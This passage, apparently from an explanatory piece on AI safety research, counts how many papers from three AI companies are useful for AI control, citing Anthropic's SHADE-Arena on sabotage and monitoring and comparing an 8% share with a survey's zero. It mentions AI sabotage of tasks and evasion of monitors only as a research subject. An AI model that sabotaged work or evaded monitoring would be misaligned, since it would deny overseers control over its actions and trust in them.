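Two of the four come from Google DeepMind and one from each of the other companies. The closest to an explicit control paper is probably Anthropic's *SHADE-Arena*, which has both sabotage and monitoring in its subtitle. The 8% can't be compared with the survey's zero, because Arb Research's lists are selective and Delaney and colleagues might have classified some of these papers as safety evaluations. Company papers useful for control have probably become more common since 2024, but nobody has since counted the same three companies' papers using the survey's categories.
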